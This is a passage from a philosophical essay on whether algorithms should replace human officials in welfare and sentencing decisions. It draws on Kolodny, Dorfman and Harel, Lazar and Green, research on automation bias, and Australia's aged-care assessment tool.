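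Kolodny's *The Pecking Order* (2023) gives a more exact account of unequal relations. He argues that people have claims against inferiority, that is, against being set beneath other people in a social hierarchy. As Kolodny's *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?* explains, one person can be another's inferior through differences in power, in the ability to give orders that people obey, or in regard, which includes respect and courtesy. The relation must be ongoing, and both parties must be natural persons. He asks what it would mean to be the equal or the inferior of Indonesia or Procter and Gamble.

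By this definition, a claimant can't be the inferior of a program that decides her case. The program may greatly affect her life, as a flood might, but it has no rank over her and she has no need to flatter it.

An official, by contrast, does have power over her. According to *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?* (Sharp, 2023), a review of the same book, Kolodny thinks the basic complaint against the state is that, beneath the robes and badges, it consists of "other people". Those people have far more power than she does, and she can't easily escape it. The state has to ensure that being subject to its power doesn't make her the inferior of the individuals who hold it.

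An office with impersonal rules is one way to give officials power over people without making those people their inferiors. In Kolodny's view, the justification for this power must give no extra weight to the official's own interests, family or friends, and the official should have no more discretion than serves the purpose of the office. If both conditions hold, claimants are subject to the office more than to the person who holds it, and a person cannot be inferior to an office.

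He illustrates the problem with a boss who has good enough business reasons either to fire an employee or to keep him. The boss says he will fire the employee unless the employee washes his car. The employee would have had no complaint if the boss had simply fired him, and the offer gives him an extra chance to keep his job, but it still wrongs him. Similarly, a welfare official who could lawfully grant or refuse a $300 emergency payment would wrong a claimant by asking them to wash his car first, because he would be using the state's power as if it were his own.

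Kolodny explains equal treatment in the same way. Suppose an official could lawfully grant or refuse exemptions to two people in identical circumstances, and she exempts only one. Kolodny thinks the problem is that the official gave herself more freedom than she needed, not that the second person has less than the first. After deciding the first case, she could have decided the second the same way without any loss to the public.

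These points give the disability office a reason to use the machine even if it doesn't produce better outcomes. If the machine serves the office's purpose at least as well, the office no longer needs its officials' discretion over claimants, and on Kolodny's principle they shouldn't exercise it. The machine also has no personal or family interests to serve. If the judgement about automated government is right, there are reasons both for and against using the machine that don't depend on outcomes.

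Sparks and Jayaram similarly describe automation as a more complete realisation of the rule of law. But following rules regularly is only part of what makes officials and citizens equal under law. *The Rule of Law and Equality* adds publicity, which requires officials to make the rules available, explain on request how they applied them, and let people argue their own cases. The South African bank check applied the same limit to everyone but gave the woman with the funeral money no chance to argue. Without such procedures, the regularity of a machine's decisions does little to make her equal under law.

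Some people will think this account leaves out the good officials can do. Kolodny holds that the objection to hierarchy comes first, and that we value equal relations partly as protection against it. Wilson doubts that this explanation is complete. He argues that courtesy and concern assure people that others won't try to subordinate them, and that people may have a claim to such relations with fellow citizens. A polite official who treats a poor claimant as he would treat anyone else gives her this assurance. A program can't give it, but she could get it from a caseworker who helps with her form, or from neighbours and doctors. Wilson's view is therefore a reason to have people in the welfare system, but only a weak reason to have them decide claims.

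Sharp doubts the foundations of Kolodny's view, and thinks Kolodny never quite explains why social hierarchy is bad in itself, apart from the harm it does to people's freedom or self-worth. Kolodny's main argument is that without claims against inferiority we couldn't explain why bribery or discrimination is wrong. If Sharp's doubt is justified, equality provides no separate reason to prefer the machine or the official, and the office should look at the consequences of using each.

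### Power over the machine

A claimant can be at the mercy of whoever controls a program even when no official at the counter stands above her. The republican theory of freedom (unrelated to the American party) concerns the power people hold over others, whether or not they use it. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition, under which someone dominates another person to the extent that he can interfere in some of her choices "with impunity and at will". A slave whose kind master leaves him alone is still unfree, because the master could change his mind and nobody would stop him.

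An official who can cut off a woman's benefit for any reason, with no prospect of review, dominates her even if he never does it. Replacing him with a program ends that relation. Hamilton reports that Sparks and Jayaram give three reasons for thinking that algorithms reduce domination: they end officials' discretion, they have no will of their own, and they aren't affected by mood, hunger or pride. But Sparks and Jayaram also accept that an algorithm might merely "transmit the will of its creators". They think automation can reduce domination if citizens have equal influence over the people in charge of it.

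The argument depends mostly on that condition. Suppose 50 officials in the disability office each decide 200 claims a year, and a minister wants to save money by refusing 500 more valid claims without changing the law. She would need each official to wrongly refuse ten more people, and any of the 50 could object or go to a newspaper. If a program decides the claims, she may need only one engineer to raise a threshold. Claimants would no longer have to please an official, but all 10,000 would depend more on the minister.

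Sharp suggests that dividing the state's power among more people makes it less objectionable, since each of them then has less. Full automation can instead concentrate that power in fewer people. This is a reason to keep officials, even if whoever held the concentrated power never used it to make claimants' outcomes worse. But officials are an unreliable check. In the Robodebt scheme, some officials misled the people who were supposed to scrutinise it. Courts, auditors and a legislature that has to approve any change to the threshold could restrain the minister even if no person decided individual claims. A published record of every change would help them.

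According to Wilson, Kolodny thinks that to control officials in a democracy, citizens must be able to determine who holds office, overrule or constrain what officials do, and give instructions that officials follow. A government that buys software it can't inspect may have none of these kinds of control over the supplier. Voters can remove the minister, but she may be unable to find out why the program refuses certain claims, or to change it without the company's agreement.

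Hamilton thinks neither individuals nor states can properly hold social media and online advertising companies to account, because these companies operate in many countries and change their products faster than governments can regulate them. A welfare department is in a better position than an ordinary user because it can write a contract, demand access to the program and refuse to pay. But those powers may be of little use if the department depends on one supplier and has dismissed the staff who knew how to do the work.

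Hamilton also points out that people may change their behaviour because of a power that never interferes with them. A man shopping online for an engagement ring may hide his browsing in case advertisements spoil the surprise. Relatives who pay an undertaker directly because of the South African bank check are adapting in the same way. This need not be domination, since people also adapt to tax law, and a stable public rule lets them do so without depending on anyone's goodwill. It would be domination if an official or a supplier could change what the check counted from one month to the next and nobody could make them justify the change.

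Votes alone may not be enough to prevent this. Sharp considers the objection that a slave who chooses his next master with a million others is still a slave. He thinks Kolodny can answer it, because being elected is only one of several conditions that office-holders have to meet. Hamilton adds that a democratic community's moral standards may violate some members' freedom. Suppose 5 per cent of adults claim a disability benefit and most of the rest want the program harsh. Claimants would have an equal vote but little protection, unless the law gave them rights they could enforce against the majority.

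A program can also support inequality between groups without anyone controlling it for that purpose. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, discusses the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke's example of a taxi driver who passes a person of colour and picks up a white person further down the queue. Gädeke sees this as part of a wider system of domination. Kolodny finds it hard to speak of domination without someone who dominates, and says instead that white people have more power than people of colour. If a program learned from past decisions to give white claimants the benefit of the doubt more often, it would sustain that kind of hierarchy even though it has no rank itself.

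The people who design automated decision systems may stand above everyone else in a hierarchy. Kolodny says that if some people have more opportunity than others to shape the frameworks within which everybody lives, they have greater power over others, and that the natural remedy is equal influence. His point applies easily to a small team that decides how a benefits program weighs evidence, though he wasn't discussing software. Having a human official at the end of the process would not reduce the team's power if the official could only read the program's result to the claimant.

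## Deciding and punishing in the name of the public

Some philosophers would object to letting a computer program decide benefits claims even if every citizen had an equal say over the team that designs it, and the team therefore had no special power over anyone. They think certain acts of the state belong to its citizens only if officials perform them in the citizens' name, which a program can't do.

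### Prisons run by companies

The argument began with private prisons. In 2009, Israel's Supreme Court struck down a law that allowed a company to run one. In *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, Alexander Volokh (2026; not the Eugene Volokh who would accept an AI judge) explains that the court objected to the company's economic motives, and would have objected even if the company treated prisoners exactly as public prisons do. He finds this objection unconvincing because a public guard may care only about his wages, while former prison officials who run a company may care a great deal about doing the job well.

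The Israeli legal scholars Dorfman and Harel defended a similar conclusion in *The Case Against Privatization* (2013), without relying on anyone's motives. They argued that a private person who does what the state orders only conforms to the order. He doesn't act as the state's agent, so his act isn't the state's. They think the state may use force on a criminal because this condemns his crime. On their view, a company could hold a thief for the right number of years, in decent conditions, without the state having condemned him.

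This theory depends on a distinction between acting for people and acting in their name. A parent who picks a school acts for the child. A lawyer who signs a contract on a client's instructions acts in the client's name, so the contract is the client's. In *Reclaiming the Public*, Dorfman and Harel hold that public institutions should act in citizens' name, which requires that their decisions be consistent with how citizens see things and that citizens bear some responsibility for them. This responsibility doesn't entitle anyone to blame a nurse in Leeds when a court in London jails an innocent man, but it does mean she shouldn't be indifferent to it, as she might be to a foreign court's mistake.

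Officials can't ask the public about every case. According to Volokh, Dorfman and Harel think officials can still defer to the public under two conditions. The officials must belong to a "community of practice", a group of officials who work out together what the public interest requires, and politicians must be able to guide and change what the group does. For example, an official who privately thinks the disability test is too strict would still apply it as her colleagues do, bring hard cases to their meetings, and follow new guidance when the minister changes. On this account, when she refuses a claim, her decision counts as the citizens' own.

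### Why an algorithm might not qualify

In 2024, Harel and Gadi Perl extended the argument to machines, claiming that decisions by AI algorithms can't count as decisions made in the name of citizens. In *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?*, a chapter of their book, Dorfman and Harel (2024) argue that a public decision must be open to discussion and debate, meaning that it must be transparent and that people must be able to participate in it and challenge it. They argue that algorithms often fail these conditions for structural reasons, not because the technology is immature, and that using them widely would distance the public from its own decisions.

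Dorfman, Harel and Perl don't always give this loss the same weight. Harel and Perl ask governments to take it into account when they consider replacing officials, so they treat it as a reason that other considerations can outweigh. In the summary of the book, Dorfman and Harel go further and call it impermissible to use AI for certain decisions. The two positions are compatible if this ban covers only what they call inherently public goods, which only the state can provide. Their main examples are punishment and wars fought in a state's own interest, such as self-defence.

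For everything else, they treat privatisation as a drawback that good results can outweigh. They add that the drawback grows over many decisions and won't be visible in any one of them. If the same is true of machines, the disability office could reasonably decide that 300 fewer mistakes a year are worth a small loss of public involvement. But a government that automated 200 offices, each for an equally good reason, might leave citizens with little involvement in how it treated people.

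As Volokh notes, Dorfman and Harel don't think representation always requires elections or consent. It requires a process that accurately identifies the citizens' point of view and decides accordingly, and a machine might one day do that better than officials. In Isaac Asimov's story "Franchise", a computer questions one man and works out from his answers how the whole country would have voted. Even if the computer is never wrong, it is hard to believe that the voters have chosen their government. Dorfman and Harel can agree, because nobody debated the choice or took part in it. But then they would be rejecting the computer for the lack of debate and participation, which a government could try to provide, rather than for any inability to see things as citizens do.

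Frost (2024), in *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, sees public administrations as communities of practice, whose members criticise each other, deal with elected politicians, and rely partly on unwritten know-how. This helps them keep track of the public's varied and changing views of its own interests. Frost argues that machine learning works with a largely incompatible kind of knowledge, and would weaken these communities even if engineers solved its problems with bias and opacity.

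An office that automates its decisions might lose what its officials learn by comparing cases. Suppose an official notices that several people she refused this month have the same little-known illness. She mentions it to a colleague who has noticed it too, and the office changes its guidance. A program could refuse all of them without anybody seeing the pattern. However, the office could keep ten officials to study and argue about the program's refusals, and they would have more time for this than officials who each decide 200 claims a year. It is also less clear than it was that machines can't contribute to these discussions. A language model can read the minutes of the office's meetings and flag that two teams treat the same illness differently, although it doesn't belong to the office as a colleague does.

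### Can't a legislature authorise a machine?

An official has the power to decide disability claims because a legislature gave that power to her office. So it seems that the legislature can authorise a program in the same way, and that the program's decisions would then be just as public as hers.

Dorfman and Harel, as quoted by Volokh, argue that a government can't make a willing private person its agent just by asking, because the tasks it assigns usually leave "broad margins of discretion". If a minister stops a man in the street and authorises him to decide a claim fairly, the man will have to fill the gaps in the law with his own opinions, and the authorisation doesn't make those opinions the public's. The same reasoning would apply to a program that fills the gaps with patterns from old cases.

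This is a good answer for decisions that leave gaps, but not for those that leave none, such as whether a household's income is below the limit for a heating allowance. Even where there are gaps, politicians might find it easier to guide a program than to guide officials. A minister can have a threshold changed in an afternoon, but retraining 50 officials would take months. So the program's weakness would have to be that it isn't part of a community of practice, as Frost argues.

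Dorfman and Harel also make an exception for an independent election commission, which they accept as a public body even though politicians may not direct it, because citizens can have good reasons to leave some matters to experts. Volokh objects that they set no clear limit on this exception. If citizens may give up political control over a commission because it will serve them better that way, they could have the same reason to adopt an accurate program. One could reply that the commissioners are at least people using their judgement on the public's behalf. But this reply assumes that a person is needed, which the theory was supposed to explain.

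Juries are another difficulty. Jurors apply their own views of what is reasonable and have no contact with other juries, and a politician who tried to guide them would be committing a crime. Volokh concludes that juries meet neither of the conditions for a public decision. Yet many people would give a jury's verdict as their first example of a decision by the community, so we should be cautious about using a theory that excludes juries to exclude machines.

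Some people may not want the state's decisions to be theirs. Fisher (2024), reviewing *Reclaiming the Public*, doubts that a divided society can have a single voice, and worries that attributing the state's decisions to citizens makes it harder for them to distance themselves from those decisions. A woman who has campaigned against long sentences for years may deny that a judge speaks in her name when he sends a teenager to prison for 30 years. If a program replaced the judge, she would not think she had lost anything of her own. Dorfman and Harel reply to such worries that the state need only be sufficiently representative overall. That is more realistic, but calling decisions the citizens' own means less when the decisions don't have to match what citizens think as closely.

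### Reasons that citizens can check

Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari reach a related conclusion without supposing that the public has one voice. They argue that courts and agencies have authority because they carry out the aims of the elected legislature, and that citizens need to be able to check that they do. On their view, a decision is legitimate only if it serves those aims, it rests on reasons that connect the law to the facts of the case, and those reasons are available to the person concerned and to the public. The argument draws on the philosopher Thomas Christiano, who thinks the state should treat people as equals and people should be able to see that it does.

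Beckman and colleagues give the example of a judge who convicts by tossing a coin. She does wrong even if the defendant is guilty, because her reason has nothing to do with what he did. Similarly, police who fined everyone with a certain sports car might catch many speeding drivers, but they couldn't tell any driver that they had evidence against him. Beckman and colleagues think machine learning often has this fault, since it classifies people by their similarity to others. Schauer's point that all judgement generalises makes this objection weaker than it looks, although it doesn't excuse the police. The police need a reading of each driver's speed, which a machine can take.

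Beckman and colleagues also argue that machine learning is opaque in several ways. Nobody can read a system's reasons off its network, and scientists can't fully explain why such systems work. The public and its politicians understand them poorly, the systems fail in ways people don't expect, and companies keep details secret. These problems need different remedies. A government can refuse to buy secret software, but it can't make a network readable by contract if nobody knows how to read it.

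Their conclusion is milder than this list suggests. They would allow even an opaque system if the institutions around it are open, meaning that the decision to introduce it is public and reasoned and that no automated process decides appeals. They also do not object to a machine taking over a step that officials never explained, such as matching a driver's face to the photograph on her licence. A program could therefore refuse a claim without explanation, as long as the claimant could appeal to a person who would give her reasons. This supports having people decide appeals, but it does not show that people must make the first decision. It is also not obvious why a program that really did give its reasons could never decide appeals.

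### Ends, procedures and authority

Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, asks more generally when people may exercise power through algorithms. He focuses mainly on systems that mediate between people and shape how they deal with each other, such as social media, search engines and chatbots. He explicitly leaves out the tools that judges use for bail and parole. But he thinks anyone who holds power has to answer three questions: what the power is for, how they use it, and who has the right to it. These questions therefore apply to a benefits office as well.

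Lazar does not object to algorithmic power in itself. He thinks algorithms could promote individual liberty, equal relations and collective self-determination, all of which he values. But he argues that making good decisions does not give someone the authority to govern, which has to come from the community itself through democratic procedures. His example is the Oversight Board that Facebook set up to review its decisions about what people may post. The board's rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures very good, but Lazar concludes that it lacks the authority to govern users because it has power over them only through the company's choice to create it.

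This is nearly the opposite of Dorfman and Harel's answer to the objection about authorisation. On Lazar's view, a legislature can give an agency the right to govern with a program, but a software company can't acquire that right by building a better program. The agency must still use its power properly, by standards that include transparency, consistency, accountability and some role for citizens in writing the rules. Lazar adds that people should be able to resist. A driver can break the speed limit to get a dying passenger to hospital and defend himself in court afterwards. If the state fitted every car with software that made speeding impossible, he would have no act to defend and no way to show that the rule was wrong.

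Lazar is particularly doubtful about giving discretion to language models. When a state gives discretion to people, it can choose reliable ones and hold them to account if they abuse it. He thinks we have no grounds to trust a model and can't hold it to account. His argument about accountability is more convincing than the one about trust, because an office that had tested a model on 10,000 claims and published the results would have some grounds to trust it, perhaps better grounds than it has to trust a newly hired official.

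### What a transparent system would fix

Volokh suggests testing an argument against privatisation by imagining a better contract that removes the fault the critic points to, then seeing what is left of the argument. The same test works for machines. Suppose the disability office replaces an opaque program with one whose rules anyone can read, and every refusal letter shows which facts the program used and how they led to the result.

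| Objection | Does a transparent program meet it? |
|---|---|
| Citizens can't check the reasons (Beckman and colleagues) | Yes, if the reasons concern the claimant's own case |
| The public can't take part in decisions or challenge them (Dorfman and Harel) | Partly, since it also takes public consultation and a working appeal |
| Nobody with the right to govern authorised it (Lazar) | No, but a legislature could |
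| Officials no longer work out the public interest together (Frost) | No |

Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that publishing how an algorithm works leaves citizens dependent on experts. She thinks counterfactual explanations do too. These tell someone what would have changed the result, for instance that she would have received the benefit if she had earned $100 less. A voter who can download 40,000 lines of code still has to trust somebody to read it for her. Most people also depend on lawyers to understand a tax statute, so the problem isn't unique to software, but it is a reason to prefer a program whose rules fit on two pages.

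If the office also consulted the public, offered real appeals and had the legislature's approval, Frost's objection would be the main one left. Dorfman and Harel would presumably still object, because they call the failure structural. But the office would have met their conditions of transparency, participation and challenge, so they could object only that no person had decided, which repeats the claim the argument began with.

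### Punishment as condemnation

A claimant can spend her benefit the same way no matter who or what decided to pay it. Punishment may be different, because part of its purpose may be to express disapproval. Sigler (2010), who also opposes private prisons, argues that a liberal state punishes public wrongs in the name of the people, and that punishment expresses society's moral condemnation of the crime.

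The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the classic version of this idea in "The Expressive Function of Punishment" (1965). He argued that punishment differs from other penalties, such as parking tickets, offside calls in football and being sacked, because it expresses resentment and disapproval as well as imposing a loss. The disapproval comes either from the authority that punishes or from the people in whose name it acts. A $1,000 tax bill and a $1,000 fine for theft cost the same, but only the fine marks someone as a wrongdoer.

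Antony Duff, a British philosopher, thinks punishment should communicate and not merely express. A person can express anger at someone who is asleep or dead, but can communicate only with someone who can understand and respond. For Duff, the state calls the defendant to answer a charge at trial. The punishment, rather like a penance, is meant to get him to see that he did wrong, repent, and make it up to his fellow citizens. He may refuse to be persuaded, and the state has to respect that, but it must still address him as someone who could be persuaded.

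These accounts suggest an argument against sentencing by machine. To condemn a man is to judge that he acted wrongly and to hold it against him. A program that outputs a four-year sentence does neither, and it can't accept his apology if he repents. The state would therefore imprison him for four years without the condemnation that was supposed to justify the punishment.

Feinberg's account leaves room for a reply, because the condemnation can come from the people in whose name the state punishes. Citizens could condemn a robber through a program, much as someone can condemn him in a letter, provided that they, or people acting for them, had reached the judgement the program conveys. A jury's verdict would supply the judgement that he did wrong. But if the program alone had calculated how severely to punish him, nobody would have judged how wrong his act was. Duff's account is harder to satisfy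 because someone must receive the offender's repentance, but the victim or a probation officer might do that better than a judge whom the prisoner will never meet again.

When a machine decides a sentence, it is more plausible that the state punishes in a defective way than that it doesn't punish at all. A man who had spent four years in prison because of a program would be baffled to hear that nobody had punished him. According to Jotwell, the legal philosopher John Gardner gave a similar warning about Dorfman and Harel's case against privatisation, arguing that putting up a "conceptual stop" is futile. Calling the punishment defective leaves open how serious the defect is and whether a fairer sentence could make up for it.

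Someone who thinks punishment exists only to deter crime has no reason to see automated punishment as defective. Suppose the fine for speeding is $200 and police catch one speeding driver in 50, so each offence costs a driver $4 on average. If cameras catch one in ten, the average cost rises to $20 and more people slow down, whether or not anyone disapproves of them. As Volokh observes, the standard economic view of law treats punishment as a way to encourage good behaviour, and the choice of who enforces it as a matter of convenience. Someone who believes in deterrence might still want a judge if people feared a public rebuke more than a printed notice. But they would value the rebuke only for its effects, and a larger fine might work just as well.

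Some retributivists, who think punishment should give offenders what they deserve, can also reject the argument. Volokh cites the political philosopher Chiara Cordelli, who points out that Dorfman and Harel give people no reason to accept it if they see punishment as mainly retribution or rehabilitation rather than communication. If a robber deserves to lose three years of liberty, a program that sentences him to three years gives him what he deserves. The objection to sentencing by machine therefore depends on the disputed view that punishment is mainly communication.

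### Speeding cameras and sentencing tables

Even to people who hold that view, some automated punishments seem harmless. For example, a camera might record a car at 38 miles an hour in a 30 zone, and software might post the owner a fine without anyone looking at the picture. Drivers complain about such fines, but they seldom object that no person condemned them. Feinberg's distinction helps explain why. An ordinary speeding fine is close to a parking ticket, since it carries little disapproval and the law fixes the amount in advance.

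It would be disturbing if a man who drove at 90 past a school received six months in prison by post, but that could be because he has much more to lose and has had no hearing, rather than because he is being condemned. A fairer test of the argument from condemnation would change only the condemnation. Suppose one woman receives an automated demand for $5,000 in unpaid tax after an honest mistake, another receives an automated $5,000 fine for fraud, and both can appeal. It does seem more important for a person to decide the fine than the tax bill, but the difference is too small to be strong evidence for the argument.

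Sentencing tables are a harder test for the argument because they make sentencing partly mechanical without a computer. The US federal guidelines use a grid with 43 levels of seriousness and six categories of criminal history. For an offender at level 20 with little or no record, the range is 33 to 41 months. From 1987 until a Supreme Court decision in 2005, judges generally had to stay within the range. English judges must impose a life sentence for murder, although they choose the minimum time in prison. Critics have called such rules harsh and rigid, but it would be strange to claim that they stop the state from condemning murderers.

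A sentencing table differs from a program that has learned from past cases in that people chose what is in the table. A commission wrote the federal guidelines and Congress could reject them, so anyone who thinks 33 months is too much for a certain crime knows whose judgement to dispute. A learned program might give one robber 38 months and another 45 because of some combination of details in their files. If a sentence is supposed to express how wrong a crime was, the extra seven months imply that the second robbery was worse, even though nobody judged that it was.

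A legislature could deal with much of this by turning the program into a table of sentences. Officials would run the program on several hundred typical cases and publish the results, which the legislature could debate and amend before adopting. Software that applied the table would then convey the legislature's view of how serious each crime is. The state would lose any benefit the program got from details that don't fit in a table, and Duff would probably still complain that a sentence from a table addresses a type of offender rather than this particular one. But the same complaint applies to the fixed sentences that judges have imposed for centuries.

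The legal philosopher Vincent Chiao made a more direct case for algorithmic sentencing in 2018. He proposed that a program could learn from past cases what sentence courts usually give for a similar crime, and that judges could use its prediction to keep their own sentences proportionate. Suppose 100 judges would sentence the same robber to between two and six years, with an average of three and a half. If he comes before the harshest judge, he gets six years for a crime that most of her colleagues think deserves far less. Her sentence does not obviously express the public's condemnation better than the average would.

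Chiao's proposal answers part of the argument from condemnation, because the program combines the judgements of many people who were condemning real offenders. But if judges have been too harsh on burglars for 20 years, the average will also be too harsh, and the program will make that harshness look like a neutral standard. Those judges also condemned other people for other crimes, so somebody still has to decide whether the new case is like the earlier ones.

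### A judge who reads out the number

A court could try to get both benefits by having a program calculate the sentence and a judge pronounce it. Suppose the program gives a robber 38 months. If the judge has heard the evidence, thinks 38 months is about right and can tell the robber why, then she condemns him and the program's figure is only advice. But if she hasn't opened the file and would have read out any number on the screen, nobody has judged how much punishment he deserves, even though her speech sounds like a condemnation.

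The judge doesn't always have to agree with the sentence. Some judges say in court that a mandatory minimum they have to impose is too long. The state still condemns the offender to that degree, because the legislature chose the minimum and the judge is applying it. But when a judge reads out a program's number against her own judgement, she may be deferring to a figure that no person chose. In that case, reading it out doesn't supply the human judgement that is missing.

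On Duff's account, the offender must also be able to answer. Before the judge reads out the 38-month sentence, she asks the robber whether he has anything to say. He tells her that his older brother planned the robbery and had beaten him the last time he refused to help. She believes him and thinks this makes him less to blame. But if she has no power to change the sentence, his answer could not have mattered.

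## What counts as a human decision, in practice and in law

Many governments promise to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve a system's output, or may change it, before it takes effect. That person's presence is not enough to make the decision a human one. For example, a judge who can only read out a sentence chosen by a program has not made the decision herself.

Suppose a program recommends refusing a disability claim and an official has to sign the refusal. For the decision to be hers, she needs authority to change the result, information about the claimant and about what the program took into account, time to consider the case, and willingness to reach a different answer. If she has 300 refusals to sign in a working day of seven and a half hours, she can spend a minute and a half on each. At that pace, she may have full legal power over the result but no opinion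 about whether any particular claimant can work.

To test whether an official is judging claims or just approving a program's results, an office could mix 100 deliberately wrong refusals into her files and stop them before they reach anyone. If she spots 80, she is judging the claims, but if she spots three, the program is in effect making the decisions. The office should also count how many correct results she overturns, because someone who disagreed with the program at random would catch some mistakes too. This is a better check than counting how often she changes results, because an official who changes one in 100 may be signing without reading, or the program may nearly always be right.

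### What oversight policies ask for

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, court rulings and guidance documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Green points out that these restrictions don't cover many of the most controversial systems, such as those in courts and child welfare, where a person already makes the final decision. An agency can also avoid the restrictions by adding someone to rubber-stamp the output.

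Another 14 require that officials keep their discretion. Under Canada's rules for federal agencies, for example, a person must make the final decision if its likely impact is high. *Loomis*, the Wisconsin ruling on risk scores in sentencing, is also in this group. The remaining seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". None defines the word precisely, but Green finds that they call for reviewers who can overrule the system, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information themselves.

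All these policies assume that people can oversee a system well if the law requires it. Green concludes that most evidence suggests they can't do so reliably.

### Deferring to the machine and overruling it badly

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. It can lead people to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, or to follow the system's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Green cites a study in which London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they actually were.

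Some of the clearest experiments come from medicine, where researchers can check the answers. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 46 per cent of the time when it was wrong. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on AI, diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. Despite the course, doctors who received some deliberately wrong advice scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the others.

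A larger experiment, reported in 2025 by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether people notice unfair advice. The participants were 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy who made hiring or lending decisions with help from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. This is a concern for governments that rely on staff to catch discrimination, although hiring and lending decisions differ somewhat from decisions on benefit claims.

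Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported more encouraging results in 2023 from experiments in the Netherlands, including one with more than 1,300 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This is evidence against a special trust in machines, but an official who accepts any expert's advice without checking it isn't judging the case either.

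In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool gives staff a risk score when someone reports possible child neglect. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that, when a fault made some scores wrong, staff were less likely to follow the wrong ones. Staff could also compare the scores with the allegations and other records, which an official who sees only a score and an "approve" button cannot do.

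People also overrule systems when they shouldn't. Green reports that judges in several parts of the United States often rejected recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. In Angelova and colleagues' bail study, most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it.

Green counts both deference and bad overrides as failures, which is right if the purpose of oversight is to protect people from harm. But they are very different to someone who values human judgement apart from its results, because a judge who wrongly overrules a score has still judged the case, and an official who signs whatever appears on her screen hasn't.

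Suppose officials in the disability office review all 10,000 of the machine's results and change 500. They correct 200 of its 600 mistakes but make 300 correct results wrong. The office now makes 700 mistakes instead of 600, but every claimant has had a human decision. That may be a bad trade, but a defender of human judgement could consider it. If the officials approved everything, the 600 mistakes would remain and no claimant would have had a human decision, though the office would still be paying the officials' salaries.

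Green would rather have institutions oversee the system. An agency would first have to show in writing that an algorithm suits the task and that any human reviewers improve its decisions. The public could then examine this justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only with democratic approval. This would probably prevent more harm than telling busy officials to be vigilant. But the people who approved the system would be responsible for a policy, so this oversight would not give a claimant anyone who had judged her case.

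### Blame without control

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described what can happen to people who supervise machines they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure and so protects the system and the people who built it. One of her examples is the Air France crash of 2009. The autopilot switched itself off over the Atlantic, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, had to deal with an emergency. Much of the discussion afterwards was about their mistakes.

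Officials who approve a program's results are in a similar position. If an official has a minute and a half for each refusal and signs a wrong one, her manager can say that a trained member of staff checked the claim. She is then officially to blame for a decision she had no real chance to make. Blaming her is a poor substitute for answerability, because she can't tell the claimant why the office thought he could work.

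Even a nominal reviewer like her has some uses. She may catch an absurd result, such as a letter telling a claimant who has died to look for work. She may notice that the program refused 40 people from the same hospital this week, and tell her manager or a newspaper. The claimant can also name her in a complaint. These benefits are instrumental, and the office could get most of them by having a few people check a sample of claims carefully.

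She only appears to provide the other things that people may want from a human decider. She hasn't responded to anything the claimant said or assessed his particular case, and she can't honestly defend the result as her own. If he had committed a crime, her signature would not express anyone's judgement of how wrong it was. She could even leave him worse off than an openly automated refusal would, because he may not appeal if he believes an official has already considered his claim.

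### Australia's aged-care assessments

Since November 2025, older Australians' funding for home care has depended on a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool. An assessor interviews the person and records what she can do, what help she already has, and anything that complicates her care. An algorithm then assigns her one of eight funding levels, from about A$10,700 to A$78,100 a year. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* reports that neighbouring levels differ by about A$5,300 to A$20,000.

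The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) show that an official called an assessment delegate formally sets the level of support under the Aged Care Act. But in October 2025 the department prepared instructions that assessors who recommend continuing home support must accept the algorithm's result. The software still had an override function for cases such as end-of-life care or a move to a nursing home. The department planned to monitor how often assessors used it and to raise any use outside the guidance with their employers.

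So an assessor may have met the woman, tested her memory and watched her struggle to stand, and be sure that the level is too low. The assessor has the information and is willing to disagree, but lacks the authority to change it. The official with 300 refusals to sign is in the opposite position, but neither of them is really making the decision.

The department restricted overrides so that people with similar needs would receive the same funding, whichever assessor they had. This is a serious reason, and outcomes are only part of it. On Kolodny's account of equality, officials should also have no more discretion than their office needs. But the reason holds only if the algorithm can identify which needs are similar.

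The evidence for removing the human decision-maker was thin. The algorithm was based on 22,002 assessments from a trial in 2023. Taylor Fry, a consulting firm that reviewed the trial data, thought it prudent to run such a system for a while without letting it determine funding, and did not review whether the system would be good enough to replace a person. According to the Hindustan Times article, experts had used people's answers to estimate how much support each person would need, and there was no public evidence about whether the resulting care worked well. A program that learns from experts can outperform them, as the model that imitated New York's judges did, but the department would have to show that this one does.

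iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the department received 834 requests for internal review. Some people had asked for a new assessment because their health had got worse, and the tool then gave them a lower level of support. The Aged Care Guide lists the outcomes of 541 requests: reviewers confirmed 92 decisions and changed 132, people withdrew 215, and the other 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed 59 per cent of the decisions they ruled on. This is not the algorithm's error rate, because people with good grounds are more likely to ask for a review and to persist with it. It does show that a review could be worth having.

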